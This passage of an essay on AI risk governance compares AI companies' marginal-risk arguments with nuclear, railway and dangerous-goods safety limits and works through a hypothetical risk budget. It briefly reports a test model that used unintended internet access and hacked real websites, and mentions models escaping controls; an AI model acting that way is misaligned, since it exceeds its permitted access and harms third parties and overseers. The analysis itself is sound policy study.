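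No company has adopted a 10% rule, but OpenAI's condition that overall risk should not "meaningfully" increase could work similarly. It doesn't put a number on "meaningfully" or set a date from which to measure the increase. A series of increases could each be too small to count as meaningful and still add up to a large one.

Both companies already use a fixed baseline date when they test whether a model could help people make weapons. OpenAI asks whether a model would give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether its model could replace a leading specialist whom a team designing new weapons would need if only the best AI models of 2023 were available. A company can't pass either test by pointing out that a rival released something just as helpful last month. The two companies could also measure the industry's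 total risk against a fixed date.

A company that still compares itself with a fixed baseline, such as 2021, ignores real changes in the world since then. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, and keeping a similar model off the market may sacrifice its benefits without making anyone safer. One solution is to report comparisons with both the fixed baseline and the current one. The company can use the current baseline to see what its next decision will change, and everyone else can use the fixed one to see how far the industry has moved.

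### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's second report under the new policy shows this reasoning in practice. Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, who went through its 186 pages section by section, was glad that it considers both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and their marginal risk given that other developers' models exist.

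Anthropic rated the absolute risk as low for each of the three threats it examined: misalignment, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. It had rated misalignment risk "very low" in February, and attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in hacking tests. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium". He also points out that nobody has strictly defined these words, so the conclusion is rather a matter of feel.

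Anthropic's extra duties, including getting approval from the board and the trust, begin only when it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high. If "high" has no number attached, the company can avoid those duties by choosing a milder word for the same risk.

Mowshowitz reports that, in the section on new biological weapons, Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given group makes a serious attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the range is from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which matches the estimates Mowshowitz says the report cites. He thinks several of the inputs are too low, given how many countries have tried to make such weapons and how often pathogens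 have escaped.

A risk of one in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year, as high as the risk from nuclear arsenals in the running example, though these weapons might kill far fewer people than nuclear weapons would. It is also an estimate of the total risk. Estimating Anthropic's marginal risk would require knowing how much lower the total would be without its models, and how much of that difference other companies' models would make up.

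Anthropic concludes that it does more good than harm by continuing to develop AI. Mowshowitz lists the benefits it claims, which include setting an example with its safeguards, publishing information about risks and supporting some safety laws. He grants that several have merit and can see both sides of the argument, but observes that Anthropic can't be objective about whether it should exist. A reader might add that these benefits depend on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would take its place, so evidence of how careful it actually is matters.

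Some of that evidence is embarrassing for Anthropic. From May 2025 until April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on some traffic from contractors. According to Mowshowitz, this left 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 people unfiltered. In another case, a model Anthropic was testing had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Mowshowitz says the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

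There is no sign that the contractors were trying to build weapons, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these failures. Mowshowitz says the disclosure made his view of the company moderately more positive. But Anthropic did not know for eleven months that one of its own filters was off, so it can hardly be confident about how its safeguards compare with a rival's. Marginal arguments depend on that comparison, and rivals have strong reasons to keep the details secret.

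Outside reviewers could help, but the trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report. The February report's section on automated research did get an external review, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the section as first received and then again in light of changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even allowing for those changes, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so its finding doesn't show that the risk was high.

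In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Under its policy, Anthropic will count a model as highly capable if the model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic may therefore have to act on its promises about highly capable models quite soon.

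### Comparing a model with a safe one

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, also lets a developer rely on a comparison with another model. Its provision for "similarly safe or safer models" requires that there be reason to think the other model is safe.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have completed the code's full risk assessment, with the developer judging its risk acceptable and sending a report to the EU's AI Office. The company making the comparison must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risk is unacceptable. A company will usually know enough about its own earlier models, but seldom about a competitor's.

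The company then has to show that the new model is similar on the particular risk. The company must not foresee any materially different way the harm could happen, and the new model should score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests. The company also must not know of any other change, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. If the model passes, the company can skip some of the work the code would otherwise require, including independent external evaluation of that risk.

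Drug regulators treat generic medicines in a similar way. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat all the original trials if it can show that its product is equivalent to one that passed them. But it could not win approval by showing that its pill was no worse than a dangerous one already in use. Under OpenAI's clause, a rival's poor safeguards can be a reason for OpenAI to weaken its own, whereas under the European provision they would make the rival's model unsuitable as a reference.

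The provision still has weak points. A model can qualify as a reference partly because it was on the market before the code, which is a small concession to the argument from accepted risk, although the company must also have no reasonable grounds to think the model unsafe. If companies used each newly approved model as the reference for the next, small differences could build up like the 10% increases, so comparing each new model with the original would be safer. The provision also doesn't limit the number of similar models, so ten companies could each match a reference with a 0.1% yearly risk and together create a risk of up to 1% a year.

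## How careful benchmarking works

Regulators in older industries also start from risks that people already live with. But they use those risks to set a limit before anyone asks for permission, and they usually set it well below those risks. This practice, called benchmarking, avoids many of the errors in the argument from accepted risk, though no method in use avoids all of them.

### A thousandth of the background

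The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted two safety goals for reactors in 1986, both concerning people who live near a plant. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that Americans generally face from other accidents, and a plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. If accidents of all kinds kill 5 in 10,000 people a year, the first goal limits the added risk to 5 in 10 million a year.

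The NRC uses the familiar risk of other accidents to help define an addition small enough to ignore. Its rule limits the risk a plant adds for its neighbours to one-thousandth of their risk from all other accidents, so it would take 1,000 such plants to double their danger. An executive who argued from accepted risk would let a single plant double it.

The goals grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes a trial proposal from the commission's advisory committee in 1980. The proposal gave two numbers for each risk, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal to aim for. The committee also considered the alternatives to nuclear power, citing an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. For the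 same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two.

The commission kept this idea in a separate goal, that the risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of "viable competing technologies". This goal largely avoids Hansson's objection, because coal and nuclear plants are alternatives to each other. The 0.1% rule is still open to the objection, because it compares the risk from a reactor with the risk of accidents such as falling off a ladder, which are not alternatives to a reactor.

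A limit set as a share of the background risk also rises with that risk. If accidents of all kinds became twice as deadly, the limit on deaths from reactor accidents would double. With the risk from nuclear arsenals at 2 in 1,000 a year, the same rule would allow a new catastrophic risk of 2 in a million a year, so the AI system in the running example would be 500 times too dangerous. But if a crisis raised the arsenals' risk tenfold, the allowance for AI would also rise tenfold, even though the world would already be in more danger. Regulators can avoid this by calculating the limit once and keeping it fixed.

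The rule can also allow a risk of extinction. A 5 in 10 million yearly chance of killing everyone would just meet the accident goal, because each person's risk would be the same 5 in 10 million, but it amounts to 4,000 expected deaths a year. The advisory committee had wanted to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, with a coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this makes 1,000 deaths in one accident count as much as about 4,000 deaths in separate accidents. The numerical guidelines the commission proposed in 1982 did not include this weighting.

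The commission also left sabotage out of the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, though it intended to keep that risk very low. The goals exclude harm to workers and the environment too. NRC staff later noted that the goals were a policy statement, not a regulation. Leaving out sabotage may be tolerable for a reactor with guards and fences, but a similar gap in a rule for AI would leave out the risk from people who use a model to make weapons.

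### Allowing for twenty systems

European railway engineers have a rule called minimum endogenous mortality, which allows for the many other machines that could kill a passenger. It starts from the death rate of the people least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15 in rich countries, which the railway standard EN 50126 puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. It then assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems at once, and gives each system an equal share:

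(2 in 10,000) ÷ 20 = 1 in 100,000 a year

All 20 systems together can therefore at most double a child's risk of dying. A developer can't claim all of the accepted risk, because 19 others have the same claim. Basing the limit on children also makes it stricter, because older people have a higher risk of dying.

The railway rule's weak point is its assumption that each person is exposed to no more than 20 dangerous systems. Nobody keeps count of these systems, and railway inspectors have no power to refuse a twenty-first. If people are exposed to 40 systems, each at its limit, their total risk is twice the intended limit. The radiation and pesticide rules are stronger here because regulators add up the actual doses. Like the NRC's goals, the railway rule also limits only the risk to each individual, so it can miss the risk of extinction.

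European transport regulators have another rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. This works well when a railway replaces its old signals, since passengers never face the risks of both systems, but it is less helpful when a new system is added without replacing anything.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares this rule with the marginal risk assessments that AI companies make. The railway rule has an agreed baseline, but AI companies variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues share the worry that a moving baseline could hide a rise in total risk.

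### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

The two British nuclear limits given earlier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, divide risks into three bands. A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, which usually means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it each year, so it causes 0.1 expected deaths a year. A filter would halve that. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £100,000 a year. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the operator would have to buy it only if it cost less than that. If the regulator instead requires safety measures unless their cost is grossly disproportionate, and sets that threshold at three times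 the benefit, the operator must spend up to £300,000 a year.

Under this duty, even an accepted risk needs further justification. An operator in the middle band can't defend the plant by pointing to another plant with the same risk, because the other plant's operator may have had no affordable way to reduce it. The AI company would have to do its longer testing even if its risk were well below that of the arsenals.

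Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the duty is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. It also requires a lot of judgement from the regulator. Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that British nuclear inspectors have to assess each plant's case individually. An inspector who knows less than the operator about what is practicable will often have to take the operator's word, and AI companies know much more about their models than any government does.

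### Lower limits for larger accidents

The British and Swiss limits on dangerous goods accidents, set out earlier, deal with the number of deaths directly. The British limit for an accident that kills N people or more is 0.1/N a year. An accident that kills exactly N people, with a probability right at the limit, therefore causes

N × 0.1/N = 0.1 expected deaths a year

whatever N is. The permitted probability falls as accidents get larger, but the permitted expected deaths stay the same. Under the Swiss formula, 0.001/N², the expected deaths fall too. An accident that kills 1,000 people may cause only a hundredth of the expected deaths allowed for one that kills ten. So the British formula treats a death the same however many others happen with it, while the Swiss one treats large disasters as especially bad.

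These formulas prevent a company from hiding a huge total risk behind a small risk to each person. But they were designed for lorries and tunnels, and they produce strange limits for extinction. For an event that kills eight billion people, the British formula allows one occurrence in 80 billion years, about six times the age of the universe. The Swiss formula allows one in roughly 60 billion trillion years. No test or calculation could show that an AI system met either limit.

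Under the British formula, killing all eight billion people is also barely worse than killing 7.9 billion, although the latter would leave 100 million survivors who could rebuild. Anyone who thinks losing all future generations matters has to add a separate limit for extinction.

### Thresholds and budgets for AI

The 2024 paper by Koessler and colleagues was an early attempt to bring these methods to AI. They propose setting a limit on the probability and severity of harm, mapping the ways an AI system could cause that harm, and working out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. A company would then test its models for those abilities and add safeguards when it finds them. They prefer to apply the limit mainly through these tests, because a company can measure what a model can do much more reliably than it can estimate how many people the model will kill.

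Careful benchmarking requires companies to set the limit before they estimate the risk, because a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. A company that splits its risk into ten categories also needs a stricter limit for each, or the total risk could be ten times what it intended.

A limit that covers harm within 12 months might miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build. Limits should also state increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

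*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats the limit as a fixed amount of risk that a developer can divide among the abilities it wants to build. A developer that wants a model to be very good at programming might allot most of the risk to cyberattacks and leave little for anything else. Every dangerous ability then requires a minimum level of protection. In one fictional example, a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking problems requires a particular level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't provide that security, it has to stop.

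A risk budget forces trade-offs that separate limits hide, but it has to cover the whole industry before developers can divide it. Campos and colleagues give, as one illustrative tolerance, a 10% yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. If ten developers each accepted that risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 65% a year.

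Somebody therefore has to set the total, and Campos and colleagues think regulators should do it through a democratic process. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. AI companies mostly do both themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a similar division of labour for AI, in which developers estimate the risks, independent experts check the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits set beforehand.

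### Harmonised thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to work out minimum standards that every company could share. For cyberattacks, they estimate the yearly harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then compare the harm with and without an advanced model. They estimate that making a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview publicly available would add about $68 billion in harm a year.

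They compare this with a figure of $1 billion from California's AI law and conclude that effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what the public would have. Their estimate of the harm from public access stays above $1 billion even if the inputs change a lot. If global cybercrime cost $100 billion a year instead of the $500 billion they assume, and AI defences cancelled all the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, the estimate would still be about $3.7 billion.

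The comparison is weaker than the arithmetic. California's figure applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total that comes mostly from many small crimes. Anterola and colleagues admit this and treat the $1 billion as a rough guide. But a billion dollars of damage from one attack is a different problem from a billion dollars of petty fraud, so a limit on one is a weak precedent for the other.

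The proposed tripwire does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would run its model several times, with a fixed amount of computing, through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Extra safeguards would be compulsory once the model's rate of complete success was distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both came out in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in six of ten in the more recent of its two evaluations, so a shared tripwire would have required extra safeguards for both. OpenAI had a threshold that triggered new safeguards. Anthropic restricted access to its model, but no published rule of its own required this because its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks.

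To test whether a model's success rate is "distinguishable from zero", Anterola and colleagues use a statistical lower bound so that one lucky attempt won't decide the result, but that bound is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would therefore count as distinguishable from zero with a probability of 18% in ten attempts and 87% in 100. They are right to insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance, since a company that could choose the number would choose a small one.

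For biological weapons, they decline to propose a number rather than multiply six guesses together. Tests mostly measure whether a model can supply information, while the hardest parts of an attack may be obtaining materials, preparing the agent and spreading it. There is no good evidence yet about how much AI helps with those stages.

### What companies say they will accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies in December 2025. All 12 scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would tolerate. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. None gave a limit that combined a probability with a severity.

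Several companies specified only part of a risk tolerance. OpenAI put numbers on severe harm, as described earlier, and xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, but neither gave the probability it would accept. A promise to prevent "severe" harm commits a company to little if it can decide afterwards whether a 1% chance of that harm was too high. Stelling and colleagues also found that no company described how it had chosen its tolerance, and almost none mentioned consulting anyone outside the company.

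The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company with a vague policy might still behave very carefully. The evaluators, from the non-profit SaferAI, marked the companies against the framework by Campos and colleagues, which several of the evaluators had helped to write. But a reader who rejects that framework can still check whether a policy contains a probability.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's earlier definition of severe harm. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record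 why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

It also leaves a safety margin. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, it may treat the model as though it has, and it says it has done so before. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about abilities, but the section on accepting risk sets no maximum acceptable probability, and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is described as a "holistic judgment". An outsider can therefore check whether OpenAI wrote down a justification, but not whether the risk was within a limit.

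### A worked example

A group of governments wants to limit the risk that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Five companies, including the one in the running example, are developing advanced systems. All the AI figures in this example are invented.

Before asking any company for an estimate, the governments state publicly which harm they mean, which unit they will use and which precedents they will consult. The unit is the combined yearly chance of catastrophe from all five developers. As precedents, they choose three limits that protect members of the public who did not volunteer for the risk. They exclude NASA's limit because astronauts choose to fly, and nuclear arsenals because nobody set a limit on their risk. They also promise to report what the British formula for dangerous goods would imply.

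The next step is to convert the limit on one person's risk of death into a limit on the chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe would kill one person in ten, so each person's risk of dying in it is a tenth of the chance that it happens. The limit on the chance of catastrophe is therefore ten times the limit for one person.

| Precedent | Yearly limit for one person | Matching yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year |
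|---|---|---|---|
| American goal for reactor accidents | 5 in 10 million | 5 in 1 million | 4,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 |
| European railway rule | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 |

The British formula for dangerous goods gives 1 in 8 billion, as before.

The governments count the industry as one source, despite the companies' objection that each of them should count as a separate plant with its own full limit. Everybody on Earth is exposed to all five AI developers, whereas someone who lives beside one reactor usually lives far from the others.

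The governments set the total at 1 in 100,000 a year. The precedents only narrow the choice, and the governments have to defend the number in public. They reject the railway figure as too loose for a danger that could kill so many people at once, and the dangerous goods figure because nobody could show that a system met it. The total is fixed, so it won't rise if the world gets more dangerous. The risk from arsenals, at 2 in 1,000, is already 200 times the total, which is a reason to reduce the arsenals, not to loosen the limit for AI.

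Half of the total goes into a reserve for new developers, models that anyone can already download, and dangers nobody has thought of. The five companies share the rest equally, so each gets 1 in a million a year. Dividing it in proportion to the risk each company currently creates would give the most dangerous company the largest share. Equal shares also keep the industry within its total however closely the companies' risks are linked, provided each company's estimate includes any danger it adds to the others' systems.

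The company submits its estimates only at this point, along with those of outside experts. The governments ask for every realistic way to get the benefits, mainly new medicines.

| Option | Lowest estimate of yearly risk | Central estimate | Highest estimate | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 8,000 |
| Release to everyone after longer testing | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 8,000 |
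| Release to vetted hospitals and laboratories | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Build a narrower medical system | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 4,800 |

Both kinds of public release are ruled out because even the lowest estimates of their risk are 100 times the company's share without the longer testing and 50 times with it.

On the central estimates, the other two options are within the share, so the governments compare them with each other. Vetted release would save 5,000 lives a year and cause 400 expected deaths, for a net gain of 4,600. The narrower system would save 4,800 and cause 80, for a net gain of 4,720. On the lowest estimates, vetted release would be better by about 170 lives a year. On the highest, it would cause 16,000 expected deaths and be worse by about 15,000. The governments approve the narrower system, although a limit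 alone would have allowed either.

If the company could show that one option would also make nuclear war less likely, that would count in that option's favour at this stage, but the existence of nuclear arsenals would not.

The company still has duties after approval. If better monitoring would halve the narrower system's remaining risk, it would prevent 40 expected deaths a year. At $6.1 million per death prevented, that benefit is worth $244 million, so under a British-style duty the company would have to spend $100 million on the monitoring.

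Finally, the governments report how their choice of precedent affects the results. With the railway figure as the total, each company's share would be 1 in 100,000, and public release would still fail on the lowest estimates. With the American figure, the share would be 1 in 2 million, and the narrower system would pass on its central estimate but fail on its highest. With the dangerous goods formula, nothing would pass. The governments would therefore refuse public release under every precedent they consulted. Their approval of the narrower system is less secure, and someone who thinks the American goal is the right model for AI has good grounds to contest it.

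### Convenient numbers

The obvious objection is that the estimates in that table would be of little use in practice. Nobody can measure a 1 in 10 million chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, so a company that needs a low number will find one, and the elaborate procedure will make it look credible.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that the uncertainty makes this easy. It doesn't require much dishonesty. If analysts estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, and they halve each one, the result falls by a factor of about 1,000. That would bring the company's central estimate for public release from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million, which is its share.

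Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and giving each step to different people, which would make it harder for them to steer the total. Regulators can also make their own estimates. These measures help, but assessors who all depend on AI companies for work might skew their estimates in the same direction without coordinating.

Nuclear regulators had a similar problem. Estimates of the consequences of a reactor accident were so uncertain that in 1982 the NRC also proposed that the chance of a large core melt should be less than one in 10,000 per year of operation. A melt happens before any deaths, so analysts can estimate its likelihood with fewer guesses. The commission wanted its numbers to aid professional judgement, not replace it. The simulated network attack could serve as a similar measure for AI, since a model either completes it or doesn't.

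Smaller failures can also expose a bad estimate. Suppose a company predicts one minor escape from its controls every ten years and then has three in one year. If its prediction were right, the chance of that would be about one in 6,500, so regulators should stop trusting the model behind it. This works only if the company has to report such failures and small escapes are related to large ones.

Another reply is that companies can't avoid the judgement by refusing to give a number. Campos and colleagues point out that developers already set a tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, but outsiders can't see what it is. If a company says "1 in a million", critics can at least ask where the figure came from. Many risk analysts would rather argue with a bad number than with the word "acceptable", though a bad number can also mislead people who would have been suspicious of the word.

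Weak estimates are also more useful for refusing a risk than for approving one. The governments could reject public release because it exceeded the limit even on the estimate most favourable to the company. Anyone arguing for a lower estimate would have had to defend a figure below any that the outside experts had offered. To approve the narrower system, the governments had to believe that a very small estimate was roughly right. A regulator who distrusts the estimates can therefore keep the limit and ask for other evidence before approving anything.

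Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against particular failures. An engineer can often show from a design that one broken part won't cause a disaster, without knowing exactly how often the part breaks. Developers can rarely do this for current AI models, because they only partly understand how the trained models work. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI whose safety people can verify. Until that research succeeds, a company that claims a one in a million risk is asking regulators to rely on the estimate alone.
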